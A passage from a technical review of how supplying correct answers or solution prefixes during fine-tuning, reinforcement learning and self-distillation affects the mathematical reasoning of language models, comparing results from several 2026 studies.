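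The two smallest penalties may be slightly underestimated. The students with those penalties were trained with a memory-saving software change, and an answer-blind student trained with the same change scored 96.2 in its only run. Measured against that student, the penalties would be 2.5 and 1.9 points.

A trainer who already has answer-conditioned chains can try dropping the answer-first ones. Doing so left 497 of the 935 chains, and students trained on those scored between 84.0 and 86.2 in three runs. Students trained on only the 438 answer-first chains scored between 64.2 and 71.8. Training on answer-blind chains for the same two groups of problems gave 94.8 and 94.0, respectively, so the answer-first chains lowered scores more than the others did, and the difference was not due to the problems they covered. Dropping them helped, but students still scored about nine points lower than those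 trained on answer-blind chains for the same problems.

Lee and colleagues got a better result by deleting only one line from each of the 438 answer-first chains, the line where the correct answer first appears. That line is typically about 300 characters, or 1.4% of the chain. The student's score rose from 64.2 to 88.8, which closed 83% of the gap to the answer-blind student.

Removing the line that states the answer before any working repaired most of the damage. This fits the earlier point that such a line trains the model to guess. It fits less well with Lee and colleagues' broader description of these chains as rationalizations that argue backward from the answer, because removing one line should not help that much if the whole chain argues backward.

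The deletion experiment is also Lee and colleagues' closest test to answer-prefix conditioning, where the trainer usually deletes the prefilled answer before training. The comparison is encouraging, but a model that continues from a prefilled answer may well restate it a few lines later. This would be easy to check using the answer-first rate.

Generating answer-blind chains from the start was the safest option in these experiments. Fine-tuning Qwen3-8B on them left its score unchanged. The fine-tuned model also beat the 90.8 scored by a model trained on the source dataset's solutions, although that dataset covers many subjects and so isn't a close match.

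### Supplying the answer only after the model fails

Few trainers would show a model the answers to problems it can already solve, so Lee and colleagues also tested STaR's rescue step, which shows the model answers only to problems it failed. They trained one student on the correct answer-blind chains and another on those chains plus the rescued ones.

With Qwen3-8B, the rescued chains made up 45.8% of the larger dataset, and adding them lowered the MATH-500 score from 95.2 to 91.2. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, they made up 27.6% and lowered the score from 92.2 to 90.7, averaged over two runs. Both scores fell even though the larger datasets contained more problems and more correct chains.

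If the harm had grown in proportion to the share of answer-conditioned chains, Qwen3-8B would have lost about 7.4 points instead of 4.0. Lee and colleagues suggest that the rescued problems also taught the model something new, which partly made up for the damage. They report no rescue run with the neutral instructions, which is unfortunate because a careful practitioner would most want to try a neutral instruction on failed problems.

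### Experiments that found similar losses

No published study appears to repeat the matched design of Lee and colleagues exactly, but two others compare answer-blind and answer-conditioned chains for mathematics.

Four months earlier, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, had found an even larger loss. They fine-tuned two copies of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, each on 800 of the model's own correct responses. The copy trained on responses written from the question alone scored 90.9 on MATH-500 and 51.0 on the 2024 AIME. The copy trained on responses written with a full worked solution in the prompt scored 65.5 and 20.2.

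Their prompt showed a correct solution and told the model to solve the original question, without asking it to argue toward a given result. A neutral instruction therefore doesn't protect the reasoning chains when the model can see the entire solution. The two studies probably differ because copying a solution is much easier than copying a final number.

Kim and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to the loss of expressed doubt. On 100 test problems, the model's responses contained an average of about 182 words such as "wait", "hmm" and "maybe" when it worked unaided, and about nine when the prompt included the full solution. They argue that these words mark places where the model notices a possible mistake and reconsiders, so a student model trained on confident reasoning loses that habit. Penalizing such words also lowered performance in a separate reinforcement learning run in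 which the model was shown no solution.

That supports the explanation that the shortened chains left open. But the responses written with the solution in view were also much shorter than the others (about 2,000 tokens against 12,000), and this fine-tuning comparison didn't control for length. Early answers and missing expressions of doubt may both do harm. Lee and colleagues' deletion experiment isolates the effect of the early answer because it left the rest of each chain unchanged, but neither study changed only the expressions of doubt in its training chains.

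Kim and colleagues' results also cast doubt on the one success in the table of eight models. They measured DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at 92.2 on MATH-500 before training, while Lee and colleagues measured it at 79.6. Kim and colleagues saw no gain from answer-blind training, so some of the improvement that Lee and colleagues found may have come from the model adapting to their test format. That would not remove the penalty, since both students took the same test, but it would mean answer-conditioned chains didn't really improve the model.

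Tang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *CoTranslator*, worked at a much larger scale, using about 285,500 mathematics problems and the large model DeepSeek-V4-Pro as teacher. They put the answer in the user prompt, labelled "expected answer", and told the teacher to reason step by step but "not reveal the answer until the end". This is close to the derive-first wording. The table gives average scores on six sets of competition problems.

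| Training chains | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answer-blind, correct ones kept | 27.2 | 43.3 |
| Answer shown, told to hold it back | 21.7 | 34.7 |
| The same, with a threat of punishment | 19.5 | 30.8 |
| Abstract skeleton first (SSR) | 7.7 | 12.4 |
| Answer shown, then "translated" | 27.5 | 36.1 |

Fine-tuning on reasoning written with the answer visible lowered scores by 5.5 to 8.6 points across six students, even though the instructions said to hold the answer back. The drop is larger than the 4.3 points Lee and colleagues found, as one would expect on harder problems. This comparison is looser than theirs because the chains written without the answer came ready-made with the dataset, and there was no control for length. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on an instruction to derive the answer first.

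The skeleton method, which did well on chatbot questions for Peng and colleagues, performed very badly here. Tang and colleagues point out that its designers meant it for following instructions, not mathematics.

Results also depended on the teacher. When Kimi-K3 wrote the chains under the same prompt, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 7.4 instead of 21.7. Kimi-K3 tended to mention the answer earlier than DeepSeek-V4-Pro did, which is consistent with the pattern across Lee and colleagues' eight models. But there was no answer-blind run with Kimi-K3, so its chains might have been hard to learn from even if it had not seen the answer.

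The last row of the table shows the results of a repair that Tang and colleagues propose. They collected about 35,700 problems with both kinds of chain and trained a 4-billion-parameter "translator" model to turn the answer-conditioned version into the answer-blind one. The translator then rewrote the chains for the whole dataset. Training on the rewritten chains closed the entire gap for Qwen3-4B-Base but only about a sixth of it for Qwen3-8B, perhaps because the larger student was learning from text written by a smaller model. Tang and colleagues estimate that the whole procedure used 36% of the computing power of answer-blind generation, which needs repeated attempts at hard problems.

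### Cases where supplying the answer helped

Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, trained a copy of Qwen3-0.6B to write reasoning when given a question followed directly by its answer. The copy learned from correct chains of reasoning that the original model had written without seeing the answer, so its training encouraged it to write in the same style. Korman then fine-tuned the original model on the copy's chains, keeping only those from which the original model could reach the right answer.

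One test used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to make a target. On puzzles the model had solved at most a quarter of the time, fine-tuning on answer-conditioned chains raised its success rate per attempt from 8% to 18%, while fine-tuning on its own correct answer-blind chains raised it to 12%. Over all Countdown puzzles, the rate stayed at 57% with answer-conditioned chains and rose to 60% with answer-blind chains. On GSM8K, the overall rate fell from 82% to 76% with answer-conditioned chains and to 81% with answer-blind chains. On the hard GSM8K problems, the rate was 15% with answer-conditioned chains and 13% with answer-blind chains.

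Even a sampler trained to avoid rationalization lowered scores on ordinary word problems by about five points, similar to the GSM8K drop that Lee and colleagues measured. The clear gain was on Countdown, where the answer is the full arithmetic expression and so contains most of the solution, as in STaR's addition problems. Korman also notes how much a Countdown answer reveals. The advantage for practitioners is coverage of puzzles the model fails to solve. In a new batch, the model failed all 32 attempts on 17% of the puzzles, and the copy wrote usable reasoning for 30% of those.

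Plain rescue worked better on questions whose answers lie in supplied documents. In *Beyond the Answer*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. The model solved 1,466 of 4,000 training questions unaided. Adding the answer to the end of each failed question produced 2,205 more reasoning chains. Training on both sets of chains gave a score of 51.0% on MuSiQue, compared with 42.6% for the unaided chains alone. Three other student models also scored higher when trained on both sets. Scores also rose on two similar tests, but fell from 62.7% to 58.7% on questions about long texts.

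The model had far more room to improve than in the mathematics experiments. Here, knowing the answer also helps it find the relevant paragraph, which it can then cite as real evidence. The comparison also does not separate the effect of supplying answers from the effect of adding 2,205 harder questions. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, wrote reasoning chains without seeing the answers. These chains covered only 2,477 questions, yet student models trained on selections of them scored between 53.9% and 56.8% on MuSiQue. When a stronger model is available, it may be better to have it attempt the questions the weaker model failed than to show the weaker model the answers.

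## Using the full answer in reinforcement learning and self-distillation

Lee and colleagues trained their student models only on a fixed set of chains, and the models got worse when those chains were answer-conditioned. In reinforcement learning, a model also keeps attempting questions unaided and earns rewards when it succeeds, so answer-conditioned chains are only part of what it learns from. Gains have been reported for several such methods. Self-distillation uses the answer less directly, because the model writes every response without it and only a second copy of the model, acting as a teacher, sees the answer.

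### ExPO adds an answer-conditioned chain to the objective

Many versions of GRPO penalize the model for drifting from its starting point. When every response in a group is wrong, only that penalty contributes to the update, which moves the model back toward its starting point.

ExPO, the method of Zhou and colleagues, supplies a signal for these questions. The trainer puts the question x and the correct answer a in the user's prompt, and the model writes a chain c that explains the answer. The training objective is then

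GRPO objective + β log p(c, a | x)

The added term, weighted by β, is ordinary fine-tuning on the chain followed by the correct answer, with only the question as input. The model writes these chains before training starts. They are off-policy, meaning they come from a different distribution than the model's samples given only the question. But they are closer to that distribution than an expert's solutions, which had a much lower probability given the question alone.

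Zhou and colleagues also built a version on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let r(y) = log[p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)], which measures how much more probable a response y has become than it was under a reference model p₀. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β[r(preferred) − r(rejected)])

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The preferred response is the answer-conditioned chain with the correct answer after it, and the rejected one is an unaided attempt. In the online variant, the model writes new versions of both at intervals, so the pairs keep up with the changing model.

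An expert's worked solution could be the preferred response instead, but the loss can then fall close to zero while the model still hardly ever writes anything like that solution. The loss depends only on how much each response's probability has changed, and the expert's solution starts out so improbable that a small rise can be enough.

With DPO, answer-conditioned chains beat expert solutions in seven of eight comparisons across two 3-billion-parameter models, two benchmarks, and the online and offline variants. The exception was Llama 3.2 on MATH in the online variant, where expert solutions scored 53.6% and the model's own answer-conditioned chains scored 50.2%. These scores are pass@4, the share of questions with at least one correct response in four attempts.

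The GRPO results are more striking. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on the three hardest levels of the MATH test.

| Training | Attempts per question | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with answer-conditioned chains (ExPO) | 4 | 86% | 76% | 23% |
| GRPO with expert solutions | 4 | 83% | 65% | 12% |
| GRPO alone | 4 | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| None (original model) | 128 | 80% | 42% | 9% |

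Level 5 has 1,324 test questions, so the gaps are far too large to be chance. After ExPO, the model solved more of these questions with four attempts per question than the original model did with 128. This is the best evidence that an answer-conditioned chain can teach a model to solve problems it had rarely solved before.

However, the starting scores look too low. Across all five levels, the original model solved about 56% of the test questions with 128 attempts at each, while its developers at Qwen reported 65.9% on the same benchmark with a single attempt. Something in the set-up, perhaps the required answer format or a length limit, probably kept the model from getting credit for questions it could solve. Part of ExPO's gain could then come from showing the model finished answers in an acceptable form. A model trained with GRPO can learn that form too, but only from responses that already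 earned a reward.

Zhou and colleagues use a first-order argument to explain why training on the model's own explanations works better than training on expert solutions. A small training step on one correct response changes the model's success rate by making that response more probable and by changing the probabilities of all other responses to all questions. The first effect is proportional to how probable the response already was, so a correct response in the model's own style should help more than an expert's. They treat the second effect as negligible, but the test scores show that training on one question helps with others, which couldn't happen if it were. The argument is a reason to try the model's own explanations, but it doesn't establish why they worked.

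### RAVR rewards explanations that beat unaided reasoning

ExPO uses explanations as the model generates them. RAVR, Lin and colleagues' method, also puts the answer in the user's prompt, but trains the model to write better explanations while it learns to reason without the answer. The same model does both, with a separate prompt for each. The prompt with the answer includes instructions to write the first-person monologue described earlier, with intermediate steps, checks and any backtracking the problem needs.

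Let ℓ(a | x, c) be the average log-probability per token of the correct answer after the question, the chain and the words "The answer is". The reward for an answer-conditioned chain is

R(c) = max(0, ℓ(a | x, c) − average ℓ(a | x, c′))

where the average runs over chains c′ that the model wrote from the question alone. Suppose the answer scores −2.0 per token after unaided chains. An explanation that raises it to −0.5 earns 1.5, and one that lowers it to −2.5 earns nothing.

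RAVR maximizes this reward minus a KL penalty on the distance between answer-conditioned and question-only reasoning. It multiplies the penalty by R(c), so an explanation that is no better than unaided reasoning has no influence. As the model improves on a question, it learns less from the answer prompt. The model also keeps training on its unaided chains. A chain can score well by simply stating the answer, as with Chen and colleagues' leak filter.

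The pilot described earlier, on 50 questions that Qwen3-1.7B had failed, gave Lin and colleagues reason to expect gains. They then trained the same model on CrossThink-QA, a set of general reasoning questions. The trained model scored 40.91 on GPQA-Diamond, 5.56 points above DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips questions whose responses are all right or all wrong.

That lead amounts to about 11 of the test's 198 questions, and RAVR's other leads were smaller. On MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, it scored 55.88 against 55.18 for plain GRPO, and it averaged 42.92 against 42.65 on mathematics. When Lin and colleagues trained on mathematics problems instead, RAVR led DAPO by about one point on mathematics and trailed it slightly on GPQA-Diamond.

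The untrained model scored only 21.46 on GPQA-Diamond, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its responses must have been unfinished or in a form the grader couldn't parse. Any training that fixed this would make the gain over the starting score look large. But it wouldn't explain the lead over DAPO, since training with DAPO could have fixed the same problem.

RAVR with groups of eight responses matched or beat GRPO with groups of 24. Lin and colleagues present this as more efficient sampling, but RAVR needs chains under both prompts, so the saving in generated text may be less than threefold. The RAVR-trained model wrote "wait" less often and "therefore" more often than the GRPO-trained model. Kim and colleagues linked the loss of expressions of doubt such as "wait" to lower accuracy, but accuracy rose with RAVR.

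### LaViDa-R1 fixes the answer at the end of the response

Both of these methods keep the answer in the prompt, while *LaViDa-R1* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) puts it at the end of the response. This is possible because LaViDa-R1 is a diffusion language model. It starts with a row of masked positions and fills them in over many steps, in any order, instead of writing from left to right. If every response in a group fails, the trainer creates a new response with the correct answer placed after the masked positions, and the model fills in the reasoning before it. Li, Zhu and colleagues call this answer-forcing.

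The layout avoids two problems that a prefilled answer causes in an ordinary model. First, the training text already has the reasoning before the answer, so the trainer doesn't have to delete anything. Second, a diffusion model learns to fill arbitrary gaps, so reasoning toward an answer in its normal place is close to its usual task, whereas an ordinary model has to write the reasoning after reading the answer.

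The forced response joins the group and receives the usual reward for a correct answer. With eight failures and one forced success, the success has an advantage of about +2.83 and each failure about −0.35. So the update strongly reinforces the reasoning the model filled in, even if that reasoning is bad.

Li, Zhu and colleagues varied how often they forced the answer. MathVista tests mathematics with images, and Lisa-Grounding tests whether the model can locate the object that a question describes.

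| How often the answer is forced | MathVista | Lisa-Grounding | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 57.8 | 63.1 | 36.2 |
| 10% | 58.9 | 65.0 | 38.0 |
| 50% | 58.0 | 64.2 | 35.4 |
| 100% | 4.1 | 5.1 | 4.2 |

Including a forced response in a small share of groups helped by one to two points, but including one in every group ruined the model. Li, Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that a forced response always earns the correctness reward, even when its reasoning is malformed. If every group contains one, most of the model's own responses also get a negative advantage. A correctness check can't detect the malformed reasoning, because the trainer supplied the answer it checks.

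### Letting only a teacher see the answer

On-policy self-distillation avoids training on answer-conditioned text altogether. Robert and Qader (2026), in *One Symptom, Three Levers*, review the method as applied to mathematics, in a field that had grown to more than two hundred papers by August 2026. One training step goes as follows:

1. The student, which is the model being trained, reads the question and writes a response. The original recipe stops it after 1,024 tokens.
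2. The teacher, a copy of the same model, reads the question, some extra information such as the answer, and the student's response. It writes nothing. At each position in the response, it computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. The trainer measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's at each position and averages the result.
4. The update moves the student toward the teacher, which usually stays frozen.

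If y is the student's response and y₍<t₎ is the part before position t, the loss is the average over positions of

KL(teacher's p(· | x, a, y₍<t₎) ‖ student's p(· | x, y₍<t₎))

Suppose a student model working on 17 × 24 has written "Twenty 24s are 480, three 24s are", and gives "72" a probability of 0.7 and the incorrect "62" a probability of 0.3. The teacher, which is given the correct product, 408, assigns "72" a probability of 0.95 and "62" a probability of 0.05. The divergence at this position is about 0.2, and the update makes the student more likely to write "72". GRPO would give the whole response one reward at the end, which wouldn't show which step to change.

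The student learns from text it wrote itself, so there is no prefill to mask or delete. The answer can still leak through the teacher's probabilities. A teacher that knows the answer may favour stating it from the first token, and the student would then learn to guess. Robert and Qader warn that overly informative hints lead students to memorize shortcuts that are unavailable at test time.

Self-distillation is appealing partly because it takes little compute. Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, compared it with GRPO by training Qwen3-1.7B for 50 steps with each method on the same mathematics problems. The self-distillation teacher saw a worked solution, as it does in OPSD, the original form of the method. Self-distillation took 0.66 GPU-hours and raised average accuracy from 34.0% to 38.0%, while GRPO took 114 GPU-hours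 and raised it to 37.1%. Average accuracy for the larger Qwen3-8B fell from 64.1% to 60.8% with self-distillation and barely changed with GRPO.

### How much the answer itself contributes

A worked solution contains far more than a final answer. In *Train Ahead, Distill Back*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) compared worked solutions, final answers, and correct responses sampled from the student. They trained Qwen3-4B with its think block disabled and averaged its scores over three mathematics competitions, on which the untrained model averaged 16.67. The last two columns show how far the teacher's probabilities were from the student's, first on the reasoning and then on the final answer.

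| What the teacher sees | Score | Divergence on reasoning | Divergence on answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 18.98 | 0.022 | 0.527 |
| Reference solution | 20.83 | 0.059 | 0.353 |
| Correct sampled response without its final answer | 25.83 | 0.070 | 0.125 |
| Correct sampled response | 27.50 | 0.075 | 0.253 |

A bare answer changes the teacher's predictions mostly at the point where the student writes its own answer, and gives the teacher little information about how to reason. Training on the teacher's predictions gained 2.3 points when the teacher was given only the answer, and 10.8 points when it was given a complete correct response. Removing the final answer from that response reduced the gain by only 1.7 points.

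Even the 2.3-point difference is uncertain. In another experiment in the same paper, Zhang and colleagues used the same base teacher with a reference solution but sampled one student response per problem instead of eight, and the score was 24.62 instead of 20.83. This change in sampling made a difference of 3.79 points, more than the answer did. Robert and Qader point out that one question on a 30-question competition is worth more than three points, and that two runs with different random seeds can differ by as much as 15 points.

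The comparison also doesn't control for how the examples were selected. When several sampled responses were correct, the teacher was given the longest one. A long example may lead a model to reason at length, whatever the example's content. No teacher in the comparison was given a long correct response to a different problem.

Li, Xue and colleagues did include such a control, and their results for the bare answer are worse. Averaged over five models, students whose teacher was given only the correct answer scored 3.7 points below the untrained models when their responses were limited to 256 tokens, and 5.0 points below at 1,024 tokens. Giving the teacher the solution to an unrelated problem lowered scores by 0.7 and 1.0 points, respectively. With the right solution, scores rose by 0.9 points at 256 tokens and fell by 1.0 at 1,024.

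In the next experiment, on problems whose answer is a whole number, the teacher saw the correct number, the same number in another form such as an equivalent fraction, or a wrong number. The scores are average accuracy on competition mathematics after 50 steps.

| Answer shown to the teacher | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo-3-7B-Think |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 34.0 | 63.5 |
| Correct | 39.9 | 57.4 |
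| Correct, in another form | 41.5 | 58.4 |
| Wrong, by a fixed rule | 42.2 | 58.9 |
| Wrong, by a random rule | 40.8 | 56.9 |

Wrong answers had about the same effect as correct ones, both for the model that improved and for the one that got worse. This suggests that the teacher didn't use the answer to judge the student's steps. If it had, wrong answers should have hurt training. For Qwen3-1.7B, the choice of problems mattered more than whether the answers were correct. The score was 35.7 with correct answers to randomly chosen problems.

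A similar wrong-answer control would be useful for answer-conditioned chains, but this one tests a different use of the answer. The teacher only gave next-token probabilities for text the student had already written, and being given the answer left its most probable token unchanged at 98% of positions. A model that writes a whole chain toward a wrong answer has many more chances to make mistakes.

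### What the audits of worked solutions found

Two audits from late 2026 tested whether even a full worked solution explains the gains of self-distillation. Both used Qwen3 models, which let users switch the think block on or off. Without any training, Qwen3-8B averaged 63.1 on three mathematics competitions with thinking on and 19.3 with it off. In the original OPSD recipe, the teacher has thinking on and the student has it off, so the teacher benefits from thinking as well as from the solution.

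In *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?*, Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the two. They trained and tested Qwen3-8B with thinking off, and got these scores from the best checkpoint of each run.

| What the teacher sees | Teacher with thinking on | Teacher with thinking off |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | 33.1 | 19.5 |
| No solution | 44.6 | 20.4 |
| The solution to another problem | 33.2 | 19.1 |

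The gains came from the teacher's thinking mode. Removing the solution made them larger, and with thinking off in both copies there was almost no gain. The students' responses also showed signs of thinking mode. With thinking-on teachers, responses became about three to six times as long. In some runs, up to 69.9% of them contained a marker that closes a think block, although the software had already closed the block before the response began.

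Qiu and Agarwal (2026), in *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance*, found the same pattern on five competitions. When a teacher with thinking on trained a student with thinking off, students whose teachers saw only the problem scored higher than the others, by 15.2 points with Qwen3-4B and 8.6 points with Qwen3-8B. They call this reasoning arbitrage, because the model uses an ability it already has in its other mode.

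The teacher could use the solution. On 44 hard problems, giving Qwen3-4B the solution raised the accuracy of its own responses from 1% to 64%, while giving it another problem's solution resulted in only 2% accuracy. But only 45.7% of the responses that Qiu and Agarwal confirmed as improvements, across three model sizes, gave a self-contained derivation. A third of them closely followed the supplied text. The teacher also flagged the error in a student's partial response at most 25.5% of the time, even when given the solution. It could replace a faulty argument with a correct one without identifying the fault, but a teacher that only assigns probabilities to the student's text needs something closer to the ability to identify faults.

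There is some evidence that showing the teacher a worked solution can improve the student slightly, if the trainer removes much of the solution's direct influence on wording. When both copies have thinking on, any gain has to come from the solution, because without it the two start out identical, the loss is zero and nothing changes. After 100 steps of the standard method, Qwen3 models ended 1.9 to 3.6 points below where they began, but with a variant called Purified OPSD they ended 0.7 to 1.9 points above it. This variant discounts what the model would predict from the solution alone and keeps the target close to the original model's predictions.

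Zhang and colleagues found a larger effect with a stronger teacher. They trained a copy of Qwen3-4B for 50 steps, kept it as the teacher, and restarted the student from the original weights. The student scored 23.24 when the teacher had no extra information, 34.07 when the teacher was given one of the student's correct responses, and 41.30 when the teacher was given one of its own correct responses. Those are gains of about 11 and 18 points, but the experiment again lacked a control with an unrelated response.

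The audits and Zhang and colleagues report different results from set-ups that look nearly identical. Adhinarta and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues each trained Qwen3-8B with thinking off for both copies and a reference solution for the teacher. On the same three competitions, the score rose from 19.3 to 19.5 for Adhinarta and colleagues and from 20.83 to 37.22 for Zhang and colleagues. Li, Xue and colleagues also saw no gain with thinking off, averaged over three model sizes. Zhang and colleagues allowed responses of up to 4,096 tokens during training, compared with 1,024 for Li, Xue and colleagues, who found in other settings that longer responses made results worse. The cause of the disagreement is unknown, so for now the 18.98 and the 27.50 can only be treated as results from one training recipe.

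Adhinarta and colleagues also re-examined SDPO, a relative of OPSD whose teacher sees a successful attempt and any error messages from running the code. SDPO's published lead over GRPO on programming came from testing on the same problems used for training. When the researchers split the problems into separate training and test sets, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's score on the training problems by 23.1 points but lowered its score on the test problems by 2.5, while GRPO raised the test score by 3.7. In science, training with SDPO on one subject lowered average accuracy in other areas by 7 to 17 points, but GRPO caused no such loss.

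They also argue that if the teacher behaved like an ideally improved version of the student, the self-distillation update should point in roughly the same direction as the reward gradient on new problems. For Qwen3-8B on mathematics, the cosine similarity between the two was between −0.16 and −0.17 for every version of OPSD, and +0.12 for GRPO with thinking off. A negative value means a very small step should lower accuracy, yet the versions with a thinking-on teacher produced the largest gains. The measure describes the first step from the original weights and poorly predicts the outcome of training.

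### Why these methods gain where supervised training loses

ExPO and RAVR started from weaker models than most of those Lee and colleagues trained, which left more room for improvement. Li, Xue and colleagues tested a version of this explanation by applying self-distillation to 11 models, using full solutions. Stronger models generally lost more performance on mathematics, although some strong models improved a little on code.

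But models that start out weak do not always improve. Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained, fell from 7.3% to 4.8% after self-distillation. After Li, Xue and colleagues had raised its score to 34.7% by fine-tuning, self-distillation cut the score to 2.0%. The two smallest Qwen models in Lee and colleagues' comparison also had the largest penalties. Results from self-distillation and supervised training therefore give the explanation mixed support, and apparently no one has tested it by running ExPO or RAVR on a range of stronger models.

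There is better evidence for having the model practice without the answer during training. When Lin and colleagues removed the part of RAVR's objective that trains on reasoning chains generated from the question alone, results got worse, especially in mathematics. The answer-forcing experiment also supports this, since the model improved when most of the training responses were its own and collapsed when every group included a forced response.

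However, a self-distilled student writes every response unaided, and its accuracy often falls anyway. ExPO, RAVR and LaViDa-R1 also give unaided attempts a reward that depends on the correct answer. This reward may be what protects the model, because reasoning that works only with the answer in view earns nothing when the model has to work without it. Lin and colleagues' experiment removed the unaided attempts and their reward together, so it can't separate their effects.

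The baselines also differ. Lee and colleagues compared answer-conditioned chains with correct answer-blind chains for the same problems, while Zhou and colleagues compared them with expert solutions and with GRPO on questions where GRPO had almost no signal. A method can beat both of Zhou and colleagues' baselines and still be worse than correct answer-blind chains. Such chains are scarce on hard problems, but the original model in the ExPO experiment found a correct answer to 9% of the level-5 test questions in 128 attempts. A matching baseline would add these chains to GRPO in the same way as the answer-conditioned ones. The ExPO results for GRPO are also pass@4 scores, which can rise even if the average response doesn't get much better.

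Researchers have directly tested how the choice of baseline affects the measured benefit of self-distillation. OPSD's advantage disappeared when it was compared with a teacher that wasn't shown the solution, and SDPO's disappeared on new programming problems. Researchers have not tested ExPO and RAVR in a comparable way. Liu and colleagues found that merely announcing an answer improved a model's reasoning, so an obvious control would be to put a blank or wrong answer in the prompt while still rewarding only the correct one. No one appears to have published such an experiment with either method.

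## Supplying only the beginning of a solution

A model that can see the final answer can copy it. If the trainer supplies only the opening of a correct solution, the answer usually lies beyond the point where the help stops, so the model has to do the remaining work itself. Training with these partial solution prefixes goes as follows:

1. The trainer collects problems that the model fails in every one of many attempts, with a correct solution to each.
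2. The trainer cuts off the opening of the solution and gives it to the model along with the problem.
3. The model continues from there several times, and each continuation earns a reward if its final answer is correct.
4. Reinforcement learning updates the model on the continuations, leaving the supplied text out of the loss.
5. The same problems also appear in training without a prefix, since the finished model will have to solve problems that way.

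### How prefix length sets the difficulty

A longer prefix generally makes a problem easier. If the model has probability p of solving the problem when it continues from the prefix, a group of eight responses is all correct or all wrong with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. That is less than 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.1 or 0.9.

In *Off-Context GRPO*, Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026) found that the average success rate on hard problems from the MATH dataset was 9% with no prefix and 79% with the whole reference solution. The success rate on a single problem can change abruptly, which an average doesn't show. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) plotted five problems separately and found that success stayed near zero until the prefix included a key idea, such as a particular lemma, and then jumped. For a problem like that, there may be no prefix length that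 gives a success rate near one half.

If the prefix is the whole solution, the model can only check it and report the answer. This trains checking poorly, because every supplied solution is correct and a model that agrees without checking earns the full reward. Agrawal and colleagues supply the whole solution only for problems that the model can't finish from 80% of it.

### Why finishing a solution may not teach a model to start one

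To solve a problem unaided, a model has to reach a useful midpoint and then finish from there. Its chance of succeeding this way is the probability of reaching the midpoint multiplied by the probability of finishing from it. Training the model to continue from a supplied prefix directly improves only the second probability.

Setlur and colleagues use an extreme case in one of their proofs. The task is a series of yes-or-no choices, and only one sequence earns a reward. With 20 choices, a model that guesses has a one in 1,048,576 chance of success. If a prefix supplies the first ten choices and the model learns the other ten, its unaided success rate rises to one in 1,024, which is high enough for it to learn the rest through ordinary practice. If the prefix supplies 19 choices, the model learns only the last one, and its unaided success rate doubles to one in 524,288. A model can therefore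 learn to finish a solution from a long prefix and still be very unlikely to solve the task without one.

In this example, learning the end of a solution does not change the beginning. A language model, however, uses the same weights for every prediction, so training on the end of a solution may also change how the model begins. The experiments have to show whether this happens reliably.

### Short openings of human solutions

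In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 256 competition problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. For each problem, they tried prefixes of a human-written solution at evenly spaced lengths and kept the shortest one from which the model solved the problem at least once. If none worked, they used a random prefix covering less than a quarter of the solution. They put the prefix in the user's prompt, labelled it as a partial response, and told the model to study it and continue. Half of the hard prompts included a prefix, and the other half gave the same problems without one.

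The table shows the percentage of problems solved without any prefix. The hard problems are the training problems, while AIME and HMMT (a tournament run by Harvard and MIT students) are separate tests.

| Training | Hard, 1 attempt | Hard, 16 attempts | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | HMMT 2025, 1 attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
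| The same with prefixes (POPE) | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| GRPO on hard problems and 1,000 easy ones | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| The same with prefixes (POPE) | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Fine-tuning on prefixes and correct continuations | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |
| Fine-tuning on full human solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |

Plain GRPO did surprisingly well on the hard problems alone. The model could evidently solve these problems, though very rarely, and once it had solved one by luck it could learn from that success. Prefixes added only two points when the model had a single attempt at each problem, but almost ten when it had 16, which means it could solve a wider range of the problems.

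Prefixes helped much more when the training set also included easy problems. Adding 1,000 easy problems cut GRPO's single-attempt score on the hard problems from 13.6% to 2.2%, while POPE's fell only from 15.5% to 14.0%. Qu and colleagues attribute GRPO's larger drop to ray interference, a known effect in reinforcement learning in which updates favour tasks where the model already earns rewards and hold back progress on the others. With a prefix, the model can earn rewards on the hard problems from the start. On the separate tests, prefixes raised scores with this mix by only 0.1 points on AIME and 3.4 on HMMT.

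In the two fine-tuning rows, the trainer uses the supplied text as a target. One run used the same prefixes as POPE, followed by correct continuations that the model had written itself, and the model's AIME score fell by ten points. Reinforcement learning after this fine-tuning solved almost no more hard problems than plain GRPO. This is good evidence for leaving a supplied prefix out of the loss, although the comparison also changes the training method from reinforcement learning to fine-tuning.

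### Why skills might carry over to the unaided problem

Qu and colleagues propose that the model combines what it learns with and without a prefix. With a prefix, it learns to finish a solution from a good midpoint. Reasoning models also revisit earlier steps, so a model continuing from a prefix often returns to ideas near the start of the problem and then practises from positions it could plausibly reach by itself.

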